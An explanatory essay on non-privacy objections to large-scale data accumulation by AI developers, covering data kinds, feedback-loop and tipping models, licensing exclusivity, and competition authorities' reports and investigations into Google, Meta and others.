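# Non-privacy arguments against large-scale data accumulation by AI developers

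## What data AI developers collect, and which objections are not about privacy

Companies that build large AI models need enormous amounts of text, code, images and records of human judgment, and the largest have spent years gathering them. *Data accumulation* means that one developer gathers and keeps large stores of training, licensed and usage data. Public argument about it mostly concerns privacy, meaning whose messages are stored and who might read them. Critics also raise objections that have little to do with privacy. They say that these stores shut out rivals and give a few firms outsized technical ability, that their holders can know things nobody else can check, and that people's writing ends up in products they never agreed to contribute to.

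### Kinds of data and stages of training

The data an AI developer holds falls into five kinds. One is *crawled web text*, which programs called crawlers copy from web pages. Some of it, such as government datasets, is free for anyone to use. But in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) points out that copyright or a site's terms still restrict a large amount of news, creative work and user posts that anyone can read. Courtney Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopoly, and writes as a critic of the large firms. Site owners have begun to resist crawling, and Cloudflare, which routes about 20 percent of the world's web traffic, now blocks AI crawlers by default.

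*Licensed archives* are collections that an owner lets a developer use under contract. The sellers include news publishers, record labels and social networks, and some of what they sell is a live feed rather than an archive. The discussion site Reddit, for example, agreed to give Google and OpenAI a steady supply of new posts in deals that Radsch values at $60 million.

Developers also pay people to create new data. Programmers, doctors, lawyers and mathematicians write problems with worked answers, or grade several answers from a model. These *expert-written examples* take up little space but cost a lot per page.

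*Usage data* is the record of what people type, click, accept or correct while using a product. It includes, for example, the record of a programmer deleting a line of code that an assistant has just suggested, or a follow-up question that shows the first answer missed the point. *Synthetic data* is training data that a model generates. A developer can have a strong model write thousands of exercises, keep those with correct answers, and train the next model on them. Radsch regards synthetic data as a derivative store because its quality depends on the model that wrote it, which itself depended on the other kinds of data.

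These kinds of data enter a model at different points. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence, data and competition* (2024), a background note by the secretariat for competition officials from the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries, divides the work into three stages, all of which use data: building a general "foundation" model, adapting it, and deploying it.

*Pre-training*, the stage that builds the model, uses by far the most data. The model predicts each next word in a vast body of text from the words before it, and software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve the predictions. Most of the text has come from crawling, with licensed archives and synthetic text added. Outsiders seldom know the proportions. The OECD secretariat noted that many firms disclosed only that they used a mix of public and licensed data.

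*Later training* turns the general model into an assistant or a specialist, and expert-written examples are most useful at this stage. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people mark answers as better or worse, and training makes the better sort more likely. Usage data can serve a similar purpose for less money. For example, a firm can run an A/B test, giving different users different versions of a product and treating their reactions as grades. Later training uses much less data, and it can cost very little. The OECD secretariat mentions Koala, which was made by further training Meta's LLaMA on openly available datasets, reportedly in six hours and for under $100. Because volume matters less at this stage, quality and rarity matter more. A hospital may be the only organisation with the records needed to adapt a model to hospital admissions.

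In *retrieval*, software searches a collection of documents while the model is answering and copies the relevant passages into the model's input. The model then writes its reply from them. The documents may be web pages, a licensed news feed or the user's own files. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters. If a publisher removes an article from the collection, later answers can no longer draw on it there, but there is no easy and reliable way to remove one article from trained parameters. Radsch reports that licensing deals frequently bundle training, later training, retrieval and live use in products into one broad grant of rights.

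### Nonrival, yet often exclusive

Economists call a good *nonrival* when many people can use it at once without using it up. Data is nonrival, so Reddit could license the same posts to two competitors without either getting less.

Nonrival data, which many firms can use at once without depleting it, can still be *exclusive*, meaning that one firm can use it and keep rivals from using it by contract, secrecy or control of the product that generates it. Reddit's posts are nonrival, but after its deal with Google, Reddit blocked other search engines' crawlers, which left Google's as the only search engine with access to the site.

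Radsch reviewed public information on licensing deals and found exclusivity between a data owner and an AI developer "extraordinarily rare". Though a critic, Radsch concludes that while this remains true, access to licensed data is unlikely to decide the competition between developers, but adds that some deals favour one company by tying the data to its cloud service. Control of the product that collects the data probably excludes more rivals than any contract does. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Google, which owns YouTube, trains its models on that material and has told other companies that doing the same breaks the site's terms. Usage data is even more exclusive, because a prompt typed into a chatbot never appears on the open web for anyone to crawl.

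Three terms from economics recur in arguments about data accumulation. A *barrier to entry* is a cost or obstacle that protects firms already in a market from newcomers. *Economies of scale* exist when the cost per unit falls as a firm produces more. *Economies of scope* exist when one firm can make two products more cheaply than two separate firms could.

AI has economies of both scale and scope, to differing degrees. The OECD secretariat cites an estimate of $191 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra, a 2023 model, a cost that does not grow with the number of customers. But each answer also uses computing power, so an extra user costs an AI firm more than it costs most websites, and the economies of scale are weaker than in older digital markets. The economies of scope come directly from the nonrivalry of data. By Radsch's count, Google runs 15 products with more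 than 500 million users each, and a record from one of them can improve a model that serves the other 14.

Both sides of the dispute also use nonrivalry to support their arguments. If copying a record doesn't diminish it, hoarding it looks wasteful and sharing it seems to sacrifice little. But a firm may be less willing to spend money collecting a record if its rivals would get a copy without paying for it.

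### How much the largest firms hold

Developers rarely publish how much data they hold, so the number of people using their products is the best public guide. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published on 29 September 2026, gives the company's weekly users as 1.2 billion. The figure was 900 million in late February, according to CTV News' *openai says has more than 1 billion active users*.

*Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, up 350 million in a year. A monthly count includes people who use the app only once that month, so it makes Google's audience look larger relative to OpenAI's, which is counted weekly. But Google also has AI features in its search engine. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* quotes the company's figures of over 2.5 billion monthly users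 for AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results, and over 1 billion for AI Mode, a conversational form of search.

Counts of what people type are older but give a better sense of the flow of data. In mid-2025, TechRadar's *Google should be worried* compared ChatGPT's 2.5 billion prompts a day with roughly five trillion Google searches a year, or about 14 billion a day. Both totals have presumably risen since. In Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years.

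None of these figures measures training data directly. Some users opt out, and a firm may discard much of what it logs. But the default settings favour collection. Radsch describes large platforms changing their terms, mostly without explicit notice, so that users, especially those on free versions, allow training on their data unless they find the setting and switch it off.

### The anonymity test

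We can separate privacy from the other objections by asking whether each objection would still stand if every record in a developer's store were perfectly anonymous and none ever leaked. Real anonymisation falls well short of this, because someone with enough outside information can often work out who wrote a record. The test is still useful because it sets aside the fear of exposure, so the other complaints can be judged on their own.

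*Market power* is a firm's ability to raise prices or let quality slip without losing its customers to rivals. If a firm removed the names from a log of five trillion searches, the log would still contain which result people clicked for each query. The firm can use that data to improve its product, which attracts more users and so produces more data, a cycle known as the data feedback loop. Anonymizing the log doesn't help a newcomer that has no access to it, so the objection still applies. Privacy can even strengthen the incumbent's position, because refusing to share its logs with a competitor protects both its users and its lead.

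*Capability advantage* means a lead in what a developer's models can do, regardless of its market share. A company that sells very little might still own the best record of how skilled chemists correct a model's mistakes. Critics worry about what a model trained on that record can do and who directs it. Neither depends on the chemists' names, so removing the names would not answer this objection either.

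The result is more mixed for *epistemic leverage*, which is power that comes from knowing what others cannot know or check, or from shaping what they know. Anonymity would prevent a firm from using a person's questions against that person. But the developer could still see from aggregate data which illnesses, grievances or investments a billion people were asking about this week, perhaps before any government or newspaper noticed. Supposing that the data never leaks makes the problem worse, because outsiders would never get to examine it.

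That leaves consent to *downstream use*, meaning the use of data after collection for a purpose other than the one for which people gave or published it. Someone who has spent ten years answering gardening questions on a forum, because they enjoy helping strangers, may resent finding the answers in a commercial product. Removing their name does not address that objection, and a writer who wanted credit would consider the removal a second injury. A newspaper has no privacy to lose in articles it printed for everyone to read, but it may object to the terms on which they are used. Radsch reported in January 2026 that websites could not in practice keep their pages out of Google's AI features without risking their place in its search results.

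The test is least certain, however, in separating privacy from consent. Both concern a person's say over information that came from them, and the same events often provoke both complaints. Meta trained its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and offered Europeans a way to opt out only after a backlash and lawsuits alleging that it had broken EU data-protection law. That law does not cover truly anonymous information, so perfect anonymity would have removed the users' legal claim under it without resolving their objection to the lack of consent.

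Which objections count as privacy objections also depends on the definition of privacy. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum ties privacy to whether information moves in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. On her account, an unexpected use can violate privacy even if nobody learns who the author is, so part of the consent objection becomes a privacy objection. The anonymity test uses a narrower definition, in which privacy is lost when somebody can connect information to a person.

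### Where the two sides part

Critics of these objections argue that accumulating data does little harm, because rivals can find substitutes for most proprietary data, each extra record adds less than the one before, and customers can use several products at once. They say the data mostly makes services better and cheaper, and that forcing firms to share it would weaken their incentive to collect it.

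Most of the economic argument depends on whether a data lead lasts, and evidence can help most with that question. It is harder to measure whether data gives a firm power over people, as distinct from a better product to sell them, partly because the firms hold the records that would show it. The two sides also disagree about whether people consent by clicking through terms of service, by posting on an open website without blocking crawlers, or only by agreeing to a specific request. The remaining dispute is over remedies. Orders issued in 2025 and 2026 make Google share some of its search data with AI rivals, but people who agree that the company's lead is a problem still disagree about whether forced sharing helps.

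## The market-power objection

Critics who think a data lead lasts usually have the data feedback loop in mind, in which users generate data and data helps attract users. If this effect is strong enough, the market *tips*, meaning that it moves towards one dominant firm.

Part of the case is historical. Stucke and Ezrachi, who study competition law, contrast the staying power of the largest technology firms with the short lives of most companies in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*. Half of the US companies that list their shares in a given year have disappeared ten and a half years later, yet Google still dominates general search even though Microsoft has spent billions on its rival, Bing. Besides data, they attribute this to causes including economies of scale, the purchase or copying of young rivals, and network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it. The history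 therefore doesn't show how much of these firms' lasting lead comes from data. Stucke and Ezrachi still draw a practical lesson from it. Competition officials have told them that their agencies missed or underrated these forces the first time, and it is much easier to keep a market open than to reopen one.

### The loop, link by link

An article in the Network Law Review, introducing a working paper by Thibault Schrepel and Sandy Pentland, describes a feedback loop for large AI models. More users make training better, which improves the later adaptation of the model, which attracts more users and brings in money for more training. Firms in such a market appear to compete for the whole market rather than for shares of it. But this account combines two loops, one of data and one of money, since a developer with many paying customers can afford more computing power even if it never looks at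 their conversations.

The data loop works only if more users produce more records that a developer can learn from. A click on the third search result is a fairly clear sign that the first two were not useful, but when a chatbot conversation stops, the user may have found the answer or given up. The records must also be hard to get elsewhere, because a small developer that can buy or generate equivalent examples loses little by having fewer users.

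The leader's extra data then has to improve its product more than the rival's data improves the rival's product. This link probably weakens as the datasets grow. A developer learns much less from the millionth request for a cover letter than from the thousandth, although rare requests may stay informative for longer.

Better quality must also attract users, who have to notice the improvement and care about it more than price or habit. Some will use two products and so supply data to both. Users can also come for reasons unrelated to quality. In the US case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta found that the company had unlawfully maintained its dominance in search through agreements, most notably those that made it the default search engine. A default brings in users and their data whether or not the product is the best one. For critics, this makes the loop more dangerous, since a firm can pay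 to start it. It also makes it harder to tell from market shares whether data caused a firm's success.

All of this has to happen faster than the technology changes, or a new kind of model will wipe out the lead before it grows. Unsurprisingly, given so many conditions, the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright told business readers that belief in an unbeatable edge from customer data is "usually wrong", as quoted in Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge*. Some markets may still meet the conditions, and economists have worked out what happens when they do.

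### A model in which the market tips

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, study two firms that take turns to invest in quality. Users pay nothing, each firm earns money in proportion to its users (from advertising, say), and everybody picks whichever product they like best at the time. If Δ is firm 1's lead in quality, its share of users is

(1 + Δ) / 2

as long as Δ lies between −1 and 1. Equal quality splits the market in half, and a lead of 1 takes all of it. To raise its quality by an amount x, a firm pays

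γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

where D is the share of users it had in the previous period. The γ term is the ordinary cost of research, which climbs steeply for large improvements. The α term is a penalty for missing data. A firm that served everybody last period pays no penalty, while a firm that served nobody pays all of it. The number α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, measures how much data matters.

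With α = 0.4 and γ = 1, values from one of Prüfer and Schottmüller's illustrations, a firm with 60 percent of users pays 0.205 to improve its quality by 0.5. A rival with 40 percent pays 0.245 for the same improvement, about a fifth more, and a firm with no users would pay 0.325.

Because improvement costs the smaller firm more, it improves its product less. The quality gap widens, more users leave, and the difference in cost grows again. Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that the longer the firms compete, the narrower the range of initial quality gaps that let both keep some users throughout. Over a long enough period, the range shrinks to almost nothing, so nearly any initial lead ends in dominance.

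When α is at least one half, the losing firm never recovers. An extra unit of quality earns a firm half a unit of revenue in the current period. A firm with no users would have to pay at least that much for its first improvement, and the leader could cancel the gain on its next turn, so the firm gives up. The leader then has little reason to improve either. In the simplest version of the model, it stops investing and keeps collecting data that it no longer uses for research. The data still deters newcomers, who know the leader could use it to respond. Prüfer and Schottmüller's *theory of harm*, their account of how this damages competition or consumers, therefore concerns too little innovation rather than high prices, since the product is free.

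A newcomer with better technology than the incumbent can still fail. If its technology is only as good as the incumbent's, it needs more than half the market immediately after launch for the market to tip its way. Better technology reduces the share it needs, but the advantage has to be substantial, so some better products never reach the market. The incumbent may buy the newcomer and combine the technology with its own data. The technology still gets used, but the market is left with a monopolist that has no reason to improve.

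A firm that wins one market can also use its lead to win another. Two markets are *connected* if user data from one makes it cheaper to improve quality in the other. Once a firm is dominant enough in its home market, entering a connected one becomes profitable, and that market can tip as well, even if established companies using older methods already serve it. Prüfer and Schottmüller call this a domino effect. The prospect of entering the second market also makes a firm compete harder for the first. Their argument concerned services such as search engines and digital maps, but it extends easily to AI. Search logs could make a chatbot cheaper to improve, and the chatbot's conversations could do the same for a shopping assistant.

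The cost formula may fit AI less well than search because it has no term for buying substitutes for user data. A developer that can pay experts to write examples, or spend more on computing, in effect faces a lower α.

The result also depends on Prüfer and Schottmüller's explicit assumption that quality has no upper limit. If there were a limit, they say, the smaller firm could catch up once the leader got close to it. It isn't obvious whether the assumption fits AI. A translation of a restaurant menu can only get so good, but people whose easy requests succeed tend to bring harder ones.

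### Two invented markets

An example with invented numbers shows how much that limit matters. Firm A has 60 million users and firm B has 40 million. Each product gets half a point of quality for every million users it had in the previous period, so A scores 30 and B scores 20. For every point of difference, half a million people move to the better product. Five million people therefore leave B, and A starts the next period with 65 million users to B's 35 million. The difference is now 15 points, so another 7.5 million leave.

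In the other market everything is the same except that learning stops at 30 million users. Both firms are past that point and both score 15, so no users switch.

| Period | No limit: A / B (millions) | Learning stops at 30 million: A / B (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| 2 | 65 / 35 | 60 / 40 |
| 3 | 72.5 / 27.5 | 60 / 40 |
| 4 | 83.75 / 16.25 | 60 / 40 |
| 5 | 100 / 0 | 60 / 40 |

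In the market with a limit, B survives even though A collects 50% more data, because B only needs enough users to reach the point where more of them stop helping. If learning stopped at 45 million users instead, A would be past the limit but B would not, and B would still lose all its users, in ten steps instead of four.

The limit also protects B only while B stays above it. If A offers a discount and wins 9 million of B's users, the market settles at 69 to 31. If A wins 11 million instead, B drops to 29 million, its product becomes slightly worse than A's, and it starts to lose more users. This is why critics worry about defaults and temporary discounts, which could push a healthy rival below the size at which it can keep up.

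### What locks people in

In the example, people switch products freely and choose only on quality. Hagiu and Wright distinguish two kinds of learning from data, and the difference affects how freely people can switch. *Across-user learning* uses one person's data to improve the product for everybody. Google Maps, for example, learns about traffic from all its drivers and shows them all the same prediction. *Within-user learning* improves the product only for the person the data came from. Google's Nest thermostat learns when one household likes the heating on, which doesn't help other households.

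Within-user learning locks people in. A household that replaces its Nest has to teach the new thermostat from the beginning, so it loses more by leaving the longer it has stayed, whereas a driver who leaves Google Maps loses only today's difference in quality. But within-user learning does little to attract newcomers. Hagiu's (2024) lecture slides, *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, show the across-user loop leading to more customers and the within-user loop leading to more usage by the same customer.

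Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model both kinds of learning with two firms that compete on price and quality. They find that the conditions for either firm to win are the same in both cases, but that the winner earns more when learning is across users. With within-user learning, customers who expect to become attached to a product know they will be better off later if the losing firm remains a strong alternative, so the winner has to offer them a better price. This explanation requires far-sighted customers, and someone choosing a chatbot for help with homework probably isn't thinking about how strong the alternatives will be next year.

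If a product learns in only one of these ways, and improves only between purchases, the product that wins in the model is also the best one for society. If it learns in both, the market may settle on an inferior product because people expect it to win. People who expect to become attached to a product want the one that others will choose, because it will improve the most, so their choice depends partly on what they expect others to do. Hagiu and Wright think that Google probably benefits from this in search, even though trying Bing costs nothing.

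AI assistants can learn in both ways. A developer can train its next model on millions of conversations, and an assistant can keep notes on each person's projects and tastes. Radsch likewise considers dominance more likely where the two combine. Radsch also cites Hagiu and Wright (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy*, on the debate over whether data advantages last or correct themselves, particularly where people use several services or where extra data adds less and less. In *Data-enabled learning*, written for the consultancy Oxera, Hagiu and Wright say that network effects from data are usually weaker than standard ones, such as those of telephone networks, and less likely to lock customers in.

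Much of the difference between the two models comes from price. Prüfer and Schottmüller's smaller firm can't win people back by charging less, because the product is already free. In Hagiu and Wright's model, a firm can sell below cost, and an entrant with less data can overtake the leader if it will eventually get more value out of data. The entrant loses money on early customers to learn from them, which is much easier for a start-up with rich investors than for a university group.

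Companies that build products on another developer's model can become tied to it as well. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, consider a firm that adapts a developer's model for its own application, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor does with models from several developers. By running the application, the firm learns where the model fails and how to instruct it, so further work on that family of models gets cheaper. Switching to a rival's model would mean repeating some of that learning. In this case the developer benefits from its customer's experience without needing to see any of the customer's records.

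Xu and colleagues work out how a developer facing a future rival would respond to this. If customers learn little from experience, the developer charges a high fee, discloses everything that helps them adapt the model, and accepts that they will leave. If experience matters more, it keeps the fee high but discloses less, because the same information would help customers adapt the rival's model. If experience matters a great deal, it charges a low fee early so that customers gain enough experience to stay. A competition authority would have trouble distinguishing that low fee from one that results from fierce competition. The strategy is harder to sustain when customers can transfer their experience to another model.

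### Advantages that need no loop

Some data advantages come from contracts and ownership, and they would exist even if users never improved a product at all.

Critics of exclusive licences usually point to Reddit. Google and OpenAI both bought its posts, so neither got exclusive training data, though the $60 million price that Radsch reports would deter a small developer more than a large one. The exclusion happened in search, where Reddit demanded that Microsoft pay as well. Reddit also agreed to use Google's cloud service for AI and to have OpenAI as an advertising partner.

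Radsch calls such arrangements *functional exclusivity*. The contract doesn't forbid sales to anyone else, but it comes with cloud hosting, computing credits or a better place in a product, which makes it costly for the data's owner to deal with others. Confidentiality clauses add to the effect by preventing publishers from comparing prices and bargaining together. Since outright exclusivity is rare, the argument depends on these side terms, which outsiders mostly cannot read.

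Large firms also benefit from timing. They collected huge amounts of web text when few sites objected and the law was unclear. Now that more owners charge or refuse, a latecomer has to pay for material the incumbents took for free, while the incumbents can cite their new licences as proof of good behaviour. Size also helps with the remaining legal risk. Microsoft and Google have promised to cover business customers against copyright claims over what their AI products generate, which a small developer could hardly afford to do. Radsch regards this promise as a weapon against competitors, though it also protects customers.

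Reusing data from one product in another may matter more than licences. Microsoft has trained AI systems on data from LinkedIn, its search engine Bing and the code-hosting site GitHub. The social network X supplied its users' posts to xAI, the developer of the Grok model. These firms had already gathered the data for another business, so reusing it costs them little. Radsch compares Microsoft's position to holding a private licence that shuts out rivals. Citing Hagiu and Wright's 2025 paper, Radsch adds that reuse is only one of several factors that favour dominance across a family of products, and that it may not concentrate any single market.

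Regulators in several countries have responded by banning firms from combining data across services. Ribera Martínez (2026) argues that these bans suit AI poorly because they conflict with how large language models work and don't distinguish learning across users from learning within one user's history, although the two affect competition differently. Ribera Martínez proposes that firms show compliance by using techniques that protect privacy in measurable ways. The criticism is persuasive where combining data mainly improves a product, but it doesn't address the disadvantage of a rival that has only one product to learn from.

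Platforms can also keep for themselves what they forbid to others. X restricted the use of its posts for outside AI training and limited other companies' access to the software interface for collecting them, while xAI continued to train on them. Google has taken a similar position on YouTube videos. A platform can fairly say that it pays to host the material and shouldn't have to supply its competitors. Critics reply that users created most of it, and that the platform did not win its audience by being good at AI. The rules raise the legal risk of crawling without physically stopping a determined crawler, and a company with a large legal department can bear that risk more easily than a start-up can.

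### Layered power and infrastructure

Radsch combines these advantages into a single account called *layered data power*. It starts with four sources of data, sorted by who controls them: the firm's own products, licences, the open web and synthetic generation. For each, Radsch looks at what the firm already holds, its control over the terms on which others get access, and the new data that its deployed products bring in. The firm's power comes from how these reinforce one another. Google's search engine supplies queries that can improve a language model. Websites depend on the same engine for visitors, so they find it hard to refuse Google's AI features, which then generate more usage data. Looking at only the search market or only the chatbot market would leave out most of these connections.

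Radsch uses this to criticise the US search case, where the court's remedies dealt with search and largely left alone the movement of data between Google's products. The account helps show where to look for market power but is less useful for judging how much a firm has. Radsch offers no threshold at which layers of data amount to dominance, and nearly every large technology company has several of them. A firm could hold all four kinds of data and still lose customers to a better model. An authority would still need the evidence that the economists' models require to decide whether the firm is dominant, such as how fast learning levels off and how easily people switch.

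The legal scholar Elettra Bietti goes further and treats data as infrastructure. Many other activities depend on infrastructure, such as a road network or a power grid, so on this view who controls the data and on what terms others may use it matter more than how many records each company owns. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model the harm comes from tipping, but if data is infrastructure, even a stable market with four large holders could leave everyone else, including publishers, hospitals and small developers, having to accept their terms.

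## How competition authorities describe data in AI

Competition authorities, the public bodies that enforce laws against monopolies and cartels, began publishing papers on generative AI in 2023. Most of the papers discuss data, and many are forecasts. An authority can study a market without accusing anyone, but to punish a company for abusing its power, it has to show that the company is dominant and that it committed a specific wrong. By late 2026 some authorities had moved from papers to cases, which mainly concern the terms on which powerful firms get their data.

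The authorities' theories of harm fall into four groups. Incumbents may hold data that newcomers need, or sign exclusive deals that keep others from getting it. A dominant firm may extract data from others on unfair terms, and sensitive data may pass between partners or merging companies. Lawyers call it *exclusion* when a dominant firm's conduct shuts out competitors, and *exploitation* when the firm uses its power to impose bad terms on customers or suppliers.

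### Data that incumbents already hold

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) observed in *AI Foundation Models: Initial Report* (2023) that developers had trained their models largely on public web data. It was concerned that the best models might come to need proprietary data as well, because the large technology firms already owned a lot of it. The CMA treated this as one possible future and also described a better one, in which many developers compete and customers switch easily between them.

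The CMA's update paper of April 2024 was more pessimistic. It warned that firms controlling critical inputs might withhold them to protect themselves from competition. The CMA had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. These deals showed how closely the large firms were tied to AI developers, but not that any developer had failed for lack of data.

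Other authorities wrote much the same that year. The French Autorité de la concurrence consulted companies and trade bodies for its June 2024 opinion on generative AI. It described data as one of several barriers to entry, along with computing power, skilled staff and money. It gave Google's ownership of YouTube as an example of an incumbent's easier access to data. In July the European Commission, the CMA and the two US antitrust agencies warned in a joint statement that a few companies could come to control specialised chips, computing power, data and expertise. The Commission's September policy brief, *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds*, drew on replies to a public call for contributions and listed similar inputs. Japan's Fair Trade Commission published a discussion paper in October that also considered whether holders of data and chips might restrict access, but it was seeking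 comments and had not reached conclusions.

In its 2024 background note, the OECD secretariat said that access to good data and access to computing power "appear vital". It also said that it was too early to tell how competition would develop and that it had not collected information from companies. The agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the authorities meet regularly and read each other's work. They mostly reasoned from the history of search and social media.

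A 2026 OECD policy brief reports that 47 developers offered language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of active models rose from 22 to 453 over the same period, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent. The OECD also found that eight developers had offered the best performance at a given price, while only two had done so three years earlier. Most held that position for no more than a few months.

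These figures are hard to reconcile with a strong data feedback loop among model makers. If users' data gave the leader a growing advantage, the same few firms should have stayed in front. But the OECD's prices are what businesses pay to use models through the cloud, and the OECD says data on market shares is hard to get. A consumer chatbot could be steadily gaining users and their data while its developer loses and regains the lead on price and performance.

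The OECD still calls the structural risks "real, persistent and expected to intensify". Those involving data include feedback loops, exclusive partnerships and the advantage of incumbents with many users. The OECD offers much less evidence on data than on other inputs. It reports that three companies had 74 percent of the cloud market in 2023 and that Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips used to train most models, but it gives no comparable figure for data. There may be no sensible way to calculate one, since a gigabyte of forum posts isn't worth the same as a gigabyte of hospital records.

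The concern has nevertheless spread. Turkey's competition authority opened an inquiry into the AI sector in April 2026 and described access to data and computing power as critical to competition, according to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Authority Launches Sector Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence*. On 4 December 2026 the G7 competition authorities held a summit in Paris on "key inputs" into AI, as announced in the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their 2024 meeting covered competition in generative AI more generally, according to the Autorité, so the narrower subject suggests that inputs have become a bigger part of the concern.

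### Data behind exclusive deals

Authorities use the word *foreclosure* for conduct that cuts rivals off from customers or from something they need. An exclusive licence could foreclose a market if the data had no good substitute and the contract lasted long enough for competitors to fall behind. In its 2024 opinion, the Autorité was concerned that large firms might sign such agreements with content owners. The OECD's 2026 brief lists exclusive access to high-quality data among the ways incumbents could shut out rivals.

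For licences, this is still a forecast. None of the papers identifies a developer that an exclusive data contract drove out of the market, which fits Radsch's finding that such contracts are rare. An authority could test the theory better than an outside researcher because it can order companies to hand over their contracts and then check how long the restrictions last, whether cloud discounts depend on them, and what rivals used instead.

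There is better evidence of exclusion by platforms, which can write it into their own rules. The European Commission is investigating YouTube's ban on rival developers training AI models on its videos. According to DW, the Commission also says that creators cannot upload to YouTube without letting Google use their data. Google has published these policies, but the Commission still has to find out whether lacking the videos harms rivals or whether they can train equally good models on other material.

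### Data taken on unfair terms

Under this theory, a dominant firm might harm a publisher by taking its articles on poor terms, even if the articles hardly improved the firm's models. The authority has to show that the publisher could not realistically refuse and that the terms were unfair, but not that the firm's data lead will last.

In 2019, before generative AI became widespread, Germany's Bundeskartellamt ruled that Facebook had abused its dominance by making people accept the collection of data about them from other websites and apps as a condition of using the network. That case concerned personal data, but the reasoning extends to a business that has to hand over its content to reach its customers.

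The Autorité applied competition law to AI training in March 2024, when it fined Google €250 million for breaking promises it had made to French publishers. The dispute concerned *related rights*, which entitle publishers to payment when online platforms reuse their articles. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Competition guiding principles* recounts that Google had trained the model behind its chatbot, then called Bard, on publishers' content without telling them or giving them an effective way to refuse. The fine also covered other broken promises, so its size doesn't show how heavily the Autorité penalised training without notice. The Autorité left open whether the law entitles publishers to payment when a developer trains on their work.

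The Autorité's findings about Google are much stronger evidence than a list of risks, because they establish what the company did. But Google's promises to publishers were part of an existing settlement, and most AI developers have made none. An authority pursuing another company would have to prove dominance and unfairness from the beginning.

At their 2024 summit, the G7 competition authorities treated notice to authors as part of the solution. According to a law firm's summary of their principles, which cites a French decision, authors should know how developers will use their data and be able to refuse. But a publisher with a formal right to refuse may still be unable to bear the consequences of doing so.

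### Data that passes between partners

AI developers often depend on companies that compete with them. OpenAI runs much of its work on Microsoft's cloud, and both companies sell AI assistants to businesses. Amazon and Google have each invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, but they also train their own models. A cloud provider may learn what its partner is building, how well its partner's products sell and what they cost to run.

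*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), examines these three relationships. Unlike most of the other authorities, the FTC had legally compelled the companies to answer questions and provide documents. The report found that some agreements gave the cloud company sensitive technical and business information that its competitors couldn't get. It warned that the partnerships could also make it harder for developers to change cloud providers, and harder for others to obtain computing power and engineers.

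The staff therefore had documents showing that information could flow between the partners, but the effect on competition was still a forecast. A cloud company that sees its partner's plans might copy them, which would give developers less reason to invest in anything their cloud provider could observe. It might also use what it learns to supply better chips, which would help the developer and its customers.

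The 2024 joint statement also warned that companies that train models on their business customers' data could expose competitively sensitive information. A supermarket's pricing plans, for example, could appear in a model's answers to another supermarket. Removing people's names from the data would not prevent this, because the sensitive information is about the company.

Merger law covers only some of these arrangements. In March 2025 the CMA decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. When one firm buys another outright, an authority can set conditions on how the buyer uses the data. In 2020 the European Commission allowed Google to buy Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, after Google promised that for ten years it would not use European users' health data for advertising. The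 question of whether to set such conditions arises again in AI with Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, whose site hosts other developers' models and datasets.

### Three investigations into how firms get data

The CMA, the European Commission and Turkey's authority have open cases on this subject. None had reached a final decision by early December 2026.

| Authority and company | Conduct at issue | Opened | Latest step |
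|---|---|---|---|
| CMA, Meta | Terms that let Meta use content from other businesses' websites | 30 October 2026 | First round of information gathering, due to run to January 2027 |
| European Commission, Google | Use of publishers' and YouTube content for AI | December 2025 | New complaint from French publishers, October 2026 |
| Turkey, Google | AI Overviews and AI Mode in search | Announced 2 November 2026 | Temporary order protecting news publishers |

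The case against Meta concerns businesses that use its platforms to reach customers. The CMA (2026) said in its press release announcing the case that Meta's terms could allow it to collect content from those businesses' own websites and use it to develop products, including AI features, without giving them a choice. News publishers are among the businesses affected, and one of their trade bodies complained. Meta planned to introduce revised terms on 30 October, postponed them to 20 November, and then paused them on 28 October to consult industry groups. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI* that Meta said it welcomed the chance to explain its approach.

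Pausing the new terms will not necessarily end the case, because the CMA's *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta's commercial terms* (2026) also covers the existing terms. The CMA must first decide whether Meta is dominant in a UK market, and it has not yet done so. It is relying on an ordinary competition law from 1998 because its powers under newer rules for digital markets are limited until it designates a firm as having "strategic market status". Google has that status in search, but Meta does not, and the CMA's board won't consider the next candidates until spring 2027.

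The European Commission's investigation of Google covers both exploitation and exclusion. The Commission is investigating whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and video creators, or gives itself privileged access to their content, putting rival developers at a disadvantage, according to its *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*. It is concerned that Google used publishers' work in its AI answers without paying them appropriately or letting them refuse, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025). The Commission has separately ordered Google to share search data with rivals, according to Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026).

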